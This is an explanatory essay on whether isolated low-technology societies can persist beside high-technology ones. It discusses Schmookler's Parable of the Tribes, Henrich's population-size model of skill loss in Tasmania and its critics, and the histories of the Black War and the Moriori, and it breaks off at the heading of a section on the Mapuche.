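# Can isolated low-technology societies persist alongside high-technology ones?

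## The question, and why coexistence is thought to be hard

The question is whether a society with simple technology can continue to exist, on its own terms, in the same world as societies with much more powerful technology. Historians, anthropologists and theorists of social evolution study this kind of coexistence, and so do some writers on global catastrophe.

A low-technology society has much less powerful tools, weapons, transport and energy use than another society that could reach it. The term is relative, so an iron-working kingdom is high-technology compared with foragers who use stone tools, but low-technology compared with a state that has steamships. Neither label is a judgment of worth. Isolation means that few people, goods, germs or ideas move between two societies. Contact is the start of regular dealings between an isolated group and outsiders.

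A society can persist in three senses. Its people can survive, it can go on governing itself, and its technology can stay low. It may persist in some of these senses but not others, so there may be no single answer to whether it persisted. In a hypothetical case, a coastal kingdom with railways and rifles annexes a valley of twenty thousand farmers who plough with oxen and fight with spears. The kingdom sends a governor and a tax collector but otherwise leaves the farms alone. A century later, the valley holds thirty thousand people who still speak the old language and plough with oxen, but a ministry on the coast decides who may own land, and judges from the coast settle quarrels. The people have survived and their technology has stayed low, but their self-government ended when the governor arrived. If the farmers had instead bought rifles, strung a telegraph line and thrown the governor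 out, they would have kept their self-government but given up their low technology.

### Schmookler's argument

Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) argued directly in *The Parable of the Tribes* that such coexistence cannot last. The book presents a general theory of how civilisations develop, starting with farming.

In Schmookler's account, hunting and gathering kept human groups small and mobile. Once people grew crops and herded animals, a society could add people and territory without any built-in limit, and in a finite world growing societies would sooner or later meet. Each must then either stop at its neighbour's border and let scarcity limit its population, or cross the border and commit aggression. Some will cross because no authority stands above the societies to stop them, a condition Schmookler calls anarchy. He defines power as "the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of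 another".

In Schmookler's parable, several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one want peace. The one that wants conquest attacks a neighbour, kills its people and takes their land. It defeats a second tribe and keeps the people alive to serve it. A third flees to a poor, remote country, and the aggressor occupies the land it left. A fourth decides to fight, and to fight well enough it has to copy whatever made the aggressor strong, whether a weapon or a tighter form of organisation. Schmookler argues that all four outcomes (destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation) spread what he calls the ways of power, because each leaves more of the land and people in societies organised for conquest or for defence against it. One ambitious tribe is enough to start the process, which does not depend on human beings being wicked by nature.

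The rest of the theory concerns selection over long periods, on the model of natural selection in biology. Schmookler writes that weaker ways of life may last beside stronger ones "for generations and even centuries", until a powerful neighbour turns on them or a distant one extends its reach. This makes the theory hard to test, because a weak society that has lasted four hundred years beside a strong one can always be explained as one that has not been eliminated yet. A single survivor therefore proves little, and only comparisons across many societies can check whether the trend runs the way he claims.

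Some of these outcomes are worse than others, judged by the three senses of persistence. Destruction ends persistence in all three senses. Absorption ends self-government, though it can leave the people alive and sometimes lets them keep their technology. Imitation preserves the people and their self-government but not their low technology. Only withdrawal preserves all three, so the case against lasting coexistence depends on showing that withdrawal eventually fails.

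Schmookler accepts that withdrawal has worked. The hunting and gathering peoples who survived into modern times did so in the least accessible places, such as African jungles, Australian deserts and the Arctic. Some had fled there, and others were the last people outsiders reached. But escape, he argues, "can only buy time for the ways of weakness", because transport improves, new methods of extraction give value to land that nobody wanted before, and growing populations need room. Rulers also get into the habit of expanding their domains, whether or not they need the territory. The British Empire took control of Australia in this way, and Brazil was pushing into the lands of the Amazonian tribes as he wrote.

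Distance has also helped large settled societies. "Remoteness buys time", in his phrase, and the civilisations of Asia carried on as before while European states competed with one another, until European power grew enough to threaten them. Unlike a band that can disappear into a forest, these dense farming populations could not move away and had to face the threat when it came.

The width of the technology gap affects which outcomes are possible, and a low-technology society that suddenly meets a high-technology one has fewer than four open to it. Foragers use land so thinly that an invader gains far more by replacing them than by ruling them, so Schmookler expects destruction to be most common where the most advanced societies meet the least advanced. The gap also affects how much a conqueror changes the people it rules. Rome changed France and Spain most, because it had to bring in its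 own methods of administration there, and had less effect on the Middle East, which already had comparable methods. Imitation takes time, so it suits societies that can watch a neighbour's strength grow gradually, but it is of little use to a people who first learn of the threat when gunboats appear offshore.

Schmookler qualifies his argument by noting that conquest does not always spread the conqueror's way of life. Holding people down by force takes more resources than tolerating their differences, as the Romans found. People also cling to their culture and pass it on to their children even under foreign rule. The Mongols conquered China more than once but had to run it by Chinese methods, because nomadic life had not prepared them to administer a large farming society. These qualifications offer little comfort to a low-technology people, though. In China the conquered side had the more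 productive economy, and Schmookler says of the tenacity of conquered cultures in general that "the very weak are not saved by this, for their resistance counts for little".

He also grants that people adopt some new things because they want them, such as antibiotics and fine silks, and he leaves open how much of modernisation came from compulsion and how much from desire. That difference matters a great deal for self-government but less for low technology, since a fishing people who all want outboard motors will stop being a low-technology people even without an aggressor.

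### What has to be true for the argument to work

The parable needs contact, an aggressor, something worth taking, and no higher authority. Any of these can be missing.

The tribes in Schmookler's parable live within reach of one another, and he makes an explicit exception for worlds whose terrain keeps societies apart. That exception lasts only as long as nobody can cross the terrain. Contact is also more dangerous than the parable suggests, because even peaceful visitors can bring catastrophic disease. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines or antibiotics before they began long sea voyages, and he judges that this would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

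The need for an aggressor looks like the easiest condition to satisfy because one is enough, but the peaceful tribes outnumber it and might combine against it. In *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'*, published in a radical environmentalist newspaper, Davis, Schmookler and Manes (1985) argued over this possibility. Christoph Manes, writing as an anarchist, proposed that communities which knew where centralised power leads would unite to stop the first of them that began to build it, without centralising power themselves. He cited Iceland as a precedent, saying it had held off feudal Europe for five centuries without a king or a standing army. The example is weaker than he claimed, because the Icelandic commonwealth is usually dated from about 930 to 1262, little more than three centuries, and several hundred miles of open ocean helped protect it.

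Schmookler replied that voluntary help may not come. Distant powers tend to treat a war as somebody else's problem until it reaches them, and he recalled that the members of the League of Nations did nothing effective when Mussolini invaded Abyssinia, despite their obligations. He still thought that collective security, together with a small peacekeeping force, might be the best arrangement available at the global level, provided that no single power was strong enough to defy the rest. That condition is hard to meet when societies' technology is very unequal.

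A conqueror also needs a reason to invade. Steep, dry or disease-ridden land may not be worth an army's effort, especially if its people fight hard. Schmookler replies, as he does to withdrawal, that what counts as worthless changes with technology and that some rulers expand for the sake of expanding. Both observations are fair, but they are arguments against permanent safety. A people could still govern themselves for three hundred years if their land stayed unprofitable to invade for that long.

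The lack of a higher authority is the condition Schmookler most wants to change. His remedy for the whole problem is a world order able to protect communities from war and from environmental damage by others, and in the debate he said he would like many of those communities to be small. In 2017, his *Better Human Story 5* described the aim as a world where societies could choose to be "weak but secure and viable". His pessimism therefore applies to weak societies in a world without law between societies, and it leaves room for their survival where a stronger power enforces such law.

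The journalist Robert Wright drew out the implications for technology. In a passage from the 2001 edition of *Nonzero*, as reproduced by AZ Quotes, he observes that Russia and Germany had little choice about modernising in the nineteenth century, when "stasis invited conquest". If societies no longer face conquest, he continues, breakneck technological advance becomes "an offer they can refuse". This is compatible with Schmookler's argument, since Wright has only removed the threat that drives the parable. Wright's premise is that war might become a relic, but it is an open question whether the threat has gone, and for whom. A small people may have no foreign army to fear and still lose its land to settlers, miners and loggers, in which case the relevant authority is whoever can keep them out.

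### The technological completion conjecture

A second reason for doubt concerns the growth of technology and does not depend on war. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He called this the technological completion conjecture. His reasoning is that even if nobody funds a line of research, general advances in instruments and understanding keep making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it or someone reaches the same capability by another route. Funding decisions therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do.

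Bostrom presents this as a conjecture that could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but remain too difficult however long people tried, or people might be able to develop one but never do so, even as research continues in other fields. The conjecture is also limited to "important basic" capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, omits those words and refers to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Sandberg points out that, taken strictly, the claim that people will build everything buildable is false. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can get the significant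 capabilities when somebody wants them.

The conjecture states that for every important capability, some society eventually obtains it. This does not imply that every society will obtain every capability, and one laboratory in one country would satisfy the conjecture. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it, and that his view of technology is compatible with large differences in deployment between parts of the world. Sandberg adds that an individual or a small group may want a technology without the whole civilisation sharing that desire. As a modern example of regional refusal, he notes that the European Union and other regions have banned or restricted genetically modified organisms, which limited their spread there even though the technology exists.

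If the conjecture is true and research continues, a low-technology society's neighbours will keep gaining capabilities while it stands still, though the conjecture gives no reason to think it must adopt what they invent. Those capabilities will include cheaper ways to cross seas, see through forest cover and make use of poor land. For Schmookler, such developments make remoteness only temporary protection. The weaker society also can't count on everyone else stopping. Bostrom notes that a decision to give up technological development would halt it only if the decision were global and permanent, binding every country and every underground movement. Sandberg also worries that the full list of capabilities may include some that could end the world, which is one motive for proposals to separate societies deliberately as a safeguard.

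### Five things that can keep societies apart

Five kinds of causes have kept unequal societies apart: distance, resistance, state policy, a stronger state's law, and a society's own rules. These causes interrupt the process the parable describes at different points, and the societies they protect persist in different senses.

Distance prevents contact. A people separated from others by enough water, as Tasmanians were before European ships arrived, needs no army or policy to keep its population, self-government and technology. But it cannot control when its isolation ends, because that depends on when other people's ships can reach it.

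Resistance can protect societies that are not remote enough to be left alone. The Mapuche of southern Chile and many hill peoples of Southeast Asia lived within reach of states that wanted to rule them, and made ruling them more trouble than it was worth. If Schmookler is right about imitation, resistance should protect self-government better than it protects low technology, because people who fight a stronger enemy for long have good reason to adopt its weapons.

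State policy here means that a government able to enforce its orders at home deliberately restricts contact or particular technologies. The leading case is Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868). Sandberg finds two other often-cited cases, the Chinese bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, highly debatable, because the Chinese measures targeted piracy and insurgency and varied considerably between dynasties, and there is little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban. From a wider survey, he concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. A state that controls its own ports and workshops meets the last condition better than most.

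A stronger state can keep a society in protected isolation by legally forbidding its own people to enter. India does this for North Sentinel Island in the Andamans, and Brazil does it for parts of Amazonia. The state acts as the higher authority missing from the parable, but it belongs to the same society that would otherwise threaten the isolated one, and the protection depends on its willingness and ability to police its own citizens.

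The group's own rules matter most in an enclave, a low-technology community that lives inside a high-technology state and depends on it for defence and law. The Amish of North America are the familiar example. They have no conqueror to fear, so Wright's condition holds for them locally and they can decline much of the technology their neighbours use. But they are in constant contact with those neighbours. The pressure comes from members who would like a telephone or a job outside, so the rules govern what members may own and do.

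## Tasmania and the Chatham Islands: isolation by sea and how it ended

Tasmania is one of the longest cases of isolation that archaeologists have studied. People walked there from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago or earlier, when lower seas exposed a land bridge. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the sea, which flooded the land bridge and formed Bass Strait, about 200 kilometres wide. Abel Tasman reached the island in 1642 but met no one, and the first recorded meeting between Tasmanians and Europeans was in 1772. For roughly ten thousand years, a few thousand people lived there with no known outside contact.

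The islanders survived, governed themselves and kept a simple technology throughout that time. Scholars disagree about whether their technology also became simpler and, if so, whether isolation was the cause. If isolation did simplify it, then distance protects a low-technology society but also makes it less able to cope with the strangers who eventually arrive.

### What the archaeology shows

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that isolation caused the Tasmanians to lose useful skills. Much of his evidence came from excavations by the archaeologist Rhys Jones. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, and men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these things and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, multi-pronged fishing spears,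 sewn bark canoes and spear-throwers, which effectively lengthen the thrower's arm.

Bone tools provide the clearest sign of change. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the island's archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned seeing one.

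The evidence for lost clothing is less direct. Aboriginal people in southern mainland Australia wore possum-skin cloaks, while the Tasmanians, who lived in a cool, wet climate, wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin. Their ancestors had lived on the same land through the coldest part of the last ice age and probably needed something warmer. Wear marks on ancient bone tools and comparisons with the mainland suggest that people made warm clothing with some of the types of tool that later disappeared.

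Fishing is the most disputed loss. By Jones's estimate, fish supplied about 21 percent of the meat Tasmanians ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, second only to seals. Fish bones then become rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they are gone from sites all over the island. European visitors reported that Tasmanians watched with surprise as sailors hauled in large catches, and refused the fish in disgust when the sailors offered it. In a lecture on the Australian islands, Jones (1978) quoted a book of 1819 whose author, William Charles Wentworth, wrote that Tasmanians "have no knowledge whatever of the art of fishing". Wentworth also called them barbarous, and he is a poor witness on his own, but later inspections of fireplaces and rubbish heaps turned up no fish either. (Shellfish were another matter, and Tasmanian women dived for them in cold water.)

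Everett Bassett proposed instead that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich points out that this doesn't explain why the fish bones stop while seal bones continue up to European contact. He adds that his argument would hold even if Tasmanians never fished, since one would still have to ask why people on a cool island with rich waters didn't start.

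### Henrich's model

Henrich's explanation begins with how people learn a craft. Suppose N people in a population are learning to make nets, and each has a skill score, z. Every learner tries to copy the best net-maker, but most end up less skilled than that person, and the usual shortfall is α. Learners' scores also differ from one another, because some forget a step and others happen on an improvement. The spread of their scores is β.

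Henrich assumes that those results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies α below the expert's score, and the tail represents the rare learners who outperform the expert. He chose this curve partly for convenience. The highest values in repeated samples from many common distributions approximately follow a Gumbel curve, so its shape can stay the same from one generation to the next.

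The change in average skill over a generation depends on a gain and a loss. The gain comes from choosing whom to copy. In a Gumbel distribution the best of N people stands above the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a learner who copies the best person starts from a higher mark than one who copies somebody at random. The loss comes from imperfect copying, and on average it is α − βε, where ε is about 0.577 (Euler's constant). It is a little smaller than α because the long tail pulls the average above the peak. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in mean skill:

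Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Average skill rises when this quantity is positive and falls when it is negative. A larger α makes decline more likely. A larger β makes improvement more likely, because the more learners differ in their mistakes, the better the luckiest one will be, and everybody copies that person next time.

Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the number of learners below which a skill declines:

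N* = e^(α/β − ε)

At exactly this size, the best of the new learners is on average as good as the expert they all copied. For a skill whose α is eight times β, the exponent is 8 − 0.577, or 7.423, and N* is about 1,670. Only about one learner in 3,000 will surpass the expert at a skill this hard, so in most generations a small population will produce no one who does.

Henrich estimated how many Tasmanians would learn a given skill from Jones's figure of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He excluded children and assumed that men and women learned different crafts, which left about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people, who were unlikely to learn anything new. In his example, average performance of the skill falls by 0.74β each generation with 800 learners but would rise by 0.87β with 4,000. Before the flood, Tasmanians had been part of a much larger network because they could exchange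 ideas with southern Australia, and the rising sea also halved their land.

The threshold climbs steeply with the difficulty of the skill, because each step of one in α/β multiplies it by about 2.7.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it from declining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A population of 800 learners can therefore keep improving at a skill with a ratio of 7 while getting worse at one with a ratio of 8. Henrich thinks this matches Tasmania, where stone tools became smaller and finer over the same millennia that bone tools disappeared. In the model, a hard skill declines until people settle for something easier to copy, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one. Every group in the model has the same mental abilities, and Henrich rejects Jones's suggestion that isolation caused a "slow strangulation of the mind".

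The model also explains why lost skills would stay lost. An inventive Tasmanian might well have made a fish-hook at some point in four thousand years, but if each generation then made slightly worse hooks than the last, the craft could vanish again without leaving a trace. Henrich prefers this to the explanation that a small population lost skills purely by chance, because too few people passed them on. Chance losses should be followed by recoveries, and they should not fall mainly on the hardest skills.

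Some archaeologists have argued instead that each change was sensible, because grease may protect skin from cold rain better than furs do, and people with plenty of seals and seabirds may not need fish. Henrich tested this argument by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land mammals in a climate at least as harsh. The Ona and Yahgan greased their skin too, but they also had sewn capes, bows, harpoons, fishing nets and bird snares. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they were never fully cut off from the continent to their north. The comparison weakens the claim that the climate made such tools useless, but it cannot separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact.

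Nobody has measured α or β for a real bone tool or fishing net. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would, and until they do, the figure of 1,670 only illustrates how the equation works. The model shows that a fall in population could cause people to lose a skill, but not whether this happened in Tasmania.

### Tests of the link between numbers and tools

If Henrich is right, larger and better-connected populations should generally have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this on Pacific islands around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this test because their populations have clear boundaries. The two earlier statistical tests, which found no effect, had used continental groups whose contact with neighbours nobody had recorded. Kline and Boyd studied ten societies that farmed and fished,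 from Malekula in Vanuatu, with about 1,100 people, to Hawaii, with about 275,000. They listed each society's tools for getting food from the sea and rated the tools' complexity. Malekula had 13 types and Hawaii 71, and across the sample the smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. However, the sample is small, and Hawaii's population is so much larger than the others that it strongly influences the result.

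In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many food-getting tools a group had and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. It remained the only significant predictor after they allowed for the risk of food running short.

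The theory fits hunter-gatherers, including the Tasmanians, less well. Dwight Read, an anthropologist who criticised Henrich's model in 2006, argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend on the length of the growing season and on how often people move camp. Where food is scarce for much of the year, a failed hunt can be fatal, so people put more work into specialised gear. Inuit groups of a few hundred people kept very complex tools, which Read used as evidence against the model in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). But one Inuit group, the Inughuit of north-west Greenland, did go through something like the loss Henrich describes. They stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s and started again in the 1860s, when migrants from Baffin Island showed them how. A few hundred people can therefore keep up difficult crafts for a long time, but they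 can lose them if a sudden run of deaths leaves nobody to teach them.

The most thorough critique of the theory came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They counted a test as adequate only if it weighed population against at least one other possible cause, such as mobility or environmental risk. Of the eight tests that qualified, two supported the theory: Kline and Boyd's and a study of food producers by Collard's group. The other six found no effect of population after accounting for other causes. Vaesen and colleagues argue that even the two positive results have a weakness, because larger societies tend to have more specialists. A full-time canoe-builder gets more practice than a farmer who builds one canoe in his life, so specialization, rather than the number of people copying, could explain why larger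 societies have better canoes.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues at the University of Montpellier had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They showed the players how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then let them learn from one another over repeated rounds. By the end, 8 of the 15 pairs were making only arrowheads, compared with 1 of the 12 groups of 16. In *United We Improve*, Ed Yong (2013) reported this result and a similar one from a separate team, and called Tasmania the classic example of a shrinking population that loses skills.

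Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, disputed what the game had shown. They reanalysed the data and concluded that being in a larger group had made each player less successful. A group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include somebody who can make the net, even if the players learn nothing from each other. They calculated that, for this reason alone, the large groups should have kept the net even more often than they did.

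Derex and colleagues (2014) answered in *Derex et al. reply* that this calculation wrongly assumes players acted independently. They estimated that a player alone would have had about an 80 percent chance of sticking to the arrowhead. About 64 percent of pairs and 3 percent of groups of sixteen should then contain no net-maker, and the actual results were close to that. Individuals in larger groups were more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). The extra chances that come with more people are also the main mechanism in Henrich's model, so evidence of their effect supports the model. But the experiment is not good evidence that individuals learn better in larger groups.

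*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a later experiment that found the opposite. People made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Among these groups, flight distances improved over the generations only when people had a single model to copy, and then by about as much as when individuals worked alone. People who saw more planes had better ones to choose from but copied them less selectively, perhaps because they could not keep so many in mind. A Tasmanian apprentice had years to watch a spear-maker, so a short session with paper planes may exaggerate this difficulty.

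These results support a link between population size and tools better among farmers and fishers than among foragers. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) describes the hypothesis as "highly debated" and raises the same possibility. It also distinguishes several reasons why population size might matter: more people make more inventions, a skill that many people know is harder to lose, and groups in contact can combine their ideas. An isolated group loses the last of these benefits, whatever its size.

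### Whether the Tasmanians lost anything important

Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether the Tasmanians had lost much. In their view, bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined and traded ochre, built waterproof shelters and made necklaces of pierced shells, all of which took more skill. They also taught much of what they knew through long songs, dances and stories. Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. By that definition, the Tasmanians dropped an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what his model predicts.

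Henrich's list is longer because it includes things that Tasmanians "likely lost, or never developed". The mainland toolkit of the eighteenth century is a poor guide to what the Tasmanians' ancestors owned when the strait opened, because mainlanders had ten thousand years to invent or borrow things. The dingo, for instance, reached the mainland only a few thousand years ago and never crossed to Tasmania. The two sides even disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the later Tasmanians' achievements, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes swam beside and pulled.

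Critics also question the model's account of learning. Fieldwork in small societies often finds that children learn crafts mainly from their parents, and Vaesen's simulations show no link between population size and skill when everyone copies a parent or the most common method. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection, since his equation gives slower change but the same threshold if people copy the expert only some of the time. His answer still assumes that learners sometimes seek out the best practitioner, and the critics doubt that anyone can assume this of an ancient population.

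They also doubt that a drop in skill would force people to abandon a tool. Suppose illness kills some people in a village that nets 100 fish a day, and the survivors net only 90. The survivors might switch to lines, as the model implies, but they could also practise more, trade for food, or keep using nets because they have fewer people to feed.

It is well established that the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools. They probably also stopped fishing, though this is disputed, and they may never have had many of the other tools they are said to have lost. Whether they lost these tools or never had them, they lived without them for thousands of years, so a simple toolkit did not threaten their survival while they were isolated. A few more tools would not have helped much once Europeans colonized the island, because most of the technological gap between Tasmania and Europe came from European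 advances. Barbed spears, for example, would have been little better than plain ones against a colony that ships could resupply.

### British settlement and the Black War

The British founded their first settlement in Tasmania, which they called Van Diemen's Land, at Risdon Cove on the Derwent River in September 1803. They wanted to keep the French from claiming the island, and they used it as a prison colony. In May 1804, soldiers there fired on a large party of Aboriginal people, and accounts of the number killed range from three to about fifty. For some years afterwards, the colonists were few and stayed mostly in the river valleys near their two main settlements. Meanwhile, sealers were taking Aboriginal women to the small islands in Bass Strait, some by trade with their families and many by force.

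As sheep farming expanded, colonists and Aboriginal people came to compete for the same land. The colony grew from roughly 2,000 settlers and convicts in 1817 to more than 23,000 by 1830, when it also had about a million sheep. The graziers wanted the grasslands of the east and midlands, where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo and had kept the land open by burning. Neither side could use this land in its own way without driving off the other, and the government in Hobart granted it to the colonists.

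The fighting that followed, which historians call the Black War, lasted from the mid-1820s to the beginning of 1832. Muskets were slow to load and unreliable in the wet, and small parties of Aboriginal fighters became skilled at drawing a man's fire and then rushing him. They attacked remote huts in daylight, burned buildings and carried off flour and blankets. Colonists often struck at night, when campfires showed where families were sleeping. In November 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in the settled districts. In October 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the country in a human chain, the Black Line, to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The men in the Line killed two people and captured two.

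By then few were left to catch. On the last day of 1831, George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur had employed as a negotiator, persuaded 26 people to come in. They were the last fighters and family members of the two peoples who had fought hardest. Aboriginal companions, including a woman named Truganini, guided and interpreted for him. He then removed the groups in the west, who had barely taken part in the war. The government sent about 200 people to a settlement at Wybalenna on Flinders Island, where most of them died, many from lung disease. In 1847 it moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, south of Hobart.

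Many estimates of Tasmania's Aboriginal population before 1803 lie between 3,000 and 7,000, and some go as high as 15,000. Estimates of Aboriginal deaths in the Black War usually run from about 600 to 900, compared with somewhat more than 200 colonists. In 2002 Keith Windschuttle put the Aboriginal toll at about 120, counting only the killings he considered well documented. Other historians replied that men who shot people in the bush had good reason not to record it. If Jones's population figure of 4,000 is right, the usual estimates of the Aboriginal war dead are 15 to 23 percent of the population. Introduced disease, the abduction of women, the resulting collapse in births, and unrecorded killings have to account for the rest of the population decline, but historians do not know in what proportions.

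The Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out with Truganini in 1876, although newspapers reported her death as that of the last Tasmanian. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, lived until 1905 and recorded songs in her own language on wax cylinders. Aboriginal women on the Bass Strait islands had raised families with the sealers, and their children and grandchildren formed a community that kept up muttonbirding (the seasonal harvest of young seabirds) and the stringing of shell necklaces. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania described themselves as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The Tasmanians persisted in the sense that their descendants are alive and identify as Aboriginal, but they lost their self-government within thirty years of the first settlement, after keeping it for longer than any state has existed.

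### The Moriori

Distance also protected the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, but the people who eventually conquered them were their distant relatives. The islands lie about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Polynesians settled them around 1500, probably from New Zealand, and then lost touch with everyone else. Their ancestors' crops could not survive the cold, so they lived on seals, fish, shellfish, birds and the kernels of the kopi tree. Without large timber, they gave up ocean-going canoes and made rafts of flax stalks and reeds that let the water wash through. The Moriori numbered only about 2,000, yet Henrich mentions them as a people of cool coasts who, unlike the Tasmanians, relied on fishing.

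The Moriori also gave up war. According to their tradition, an early leader named Nunuku-whenua ended a period of feuding by forbidding killing. Men with a quarrel could fight with a staff about as thick as a thumb, but had to stop when one of them drew blood. Such a rule is easier to keep on a small group of islands where every neighbour accepts it. The rule resembled the agreement among peaceful tribes that Schmookler's critics hoped for, and it lasted for centuries because no outsiders were there to break it.

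A British ship, the *Chatham*, came upon the islands in November 1791, and its crew shot a Moriori man in a scuffle on the beach. Moriori elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and resolved to meet later visitors with signs of peace. Sealers and whalers followed, bringing diseases that reduced the population to about 1,700 by 1835. Some of these ships had Māori crewmen, who took home reports of islands with plenty of food and inhabitants who did not fight.

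Muskets were still quite new to the Māori. A few northern tribes had begun to buy them from European traders early in the century, and in 1807 or 1808 the Ngāpuhi took some into a battle that they lost. The large-scale use of guns began after 1821, when the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with several hundred of them. After his raids, other tribes had to acquire muskets or be at the mercy of those who had them. They traded flax, pigs and potatoes for guns, and the wars that followed killed perhaps 20,000 people and pushed many others off their land.

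Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two tribes from Taranaki on the west coast of the North Island, were among the displaced. Better-armed enemies to the north had pressured them into moving to the area of present-day Wellington, where they were still insecure. In 1835 they commandeered a European brig, the *Lord Rodney*, and made its crew carry about 900 men, women and children to the Chathams in two voyages, in November and December. In Schmookler's terms, these tribes had withdrawn from one aggressor and imitated its weapons, then became aggressors themselves.

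A generation earlier, the Māori could not have invaded the Chathams, because they fought with clubs and spears of wood and stone and had no regular means of reaching the islands. The gap between them and the Moriori opened within about thirty years, through guns and a ship that others had built. An isolated society is therefore threatened both by the inventors of a powerful technology and by any neighbour who can buy, borrow or steal it. That neighbour may have little reason to hold back, especially after losing its own land to people who got the weapons first.

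The newcomers walked across the islands, claiming the land section by section. The Moriori held a council at Te Awapātiki. They outnumbered the invaders by nearly two to one, and some argued that Nunuku's rule was meant for quarrels among themselves and did not bind them against strangers who intended to kill. Two senior men, Tapata and Torea, answered that the rule was a sacred obligation and that the Moriori would lose their standing as a people if they broke it. The council agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources.

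The invaders attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed between 200 and 300 people, ate some of the dead, following their own customs of war, and enslaved the rest. They separated families and forbade Moriori to marry one another. Disease, overwork and hunger killed many more, and Moriori elders said that others had died of despair. In 1862 the elders listed 101 living Moriori.

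It is impossible to know whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered their attackers and knew the ground, but they had no weapons of war and none of them had ever fought a battle. Their attackers had spent years fighting with guns. Even a victory might have brought only a short reprieve, because ships were by then passing regularly.

Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but this did little for the Moriori. Slavery continued until the resident magistrate proclaimed its end in 1863. In 1870 the Native Land Court, which the colonial government had set up to turn customary ownership into legal title, heard the competing claims to the islands. It based its decision on who had held the land in 1840, when Britain assumed sovereignty over New Zealand, and ruled that Ngāti Mutunga had held it by conquest. It gave them more than 97 percent of the land, although most of them had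 returned to Taranaki by 1870. The Moriori, who had held all of it until 1835, received less than 3 percent.

Many New Zealanders came to believe that the Moriori had died out, particularly after Tommy Solomon, described as the last man of unmixed Moriori descent, died in 1933. But he and other Moriori had children, and roughly a thousand people now identify as Moriori. In 2001 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Crown's treaty obligations, found that the Crown should have ended the enslavement of the Moriori much sooner and that the 1870 award had been unjust. Parliament passed a settlement into law in November 2021. It includes an apology, an agreed account of what happened, the return of some culturally important land and a payment of NZ$18 million. Under the settlement, the Moriori remain a people within the New Zealand state.

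## The Mapuche and upland Southeast Asia: societies too costly to conquer

The country of the Mapuche, in southern Chile, began at the Biobío river, about 400 kilometres south of Santiago, and Spanish soldiers could reach it by land. The Mapuche lived in scattered family settlements, grew potatoes and maize, and fought with clubs, pikes and arrows. Even so, they governed themselves from about 1600 until the early 1880s, first beside the Spanish Empire and then beside the Chilean republic.

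### The frontier on the Biobío

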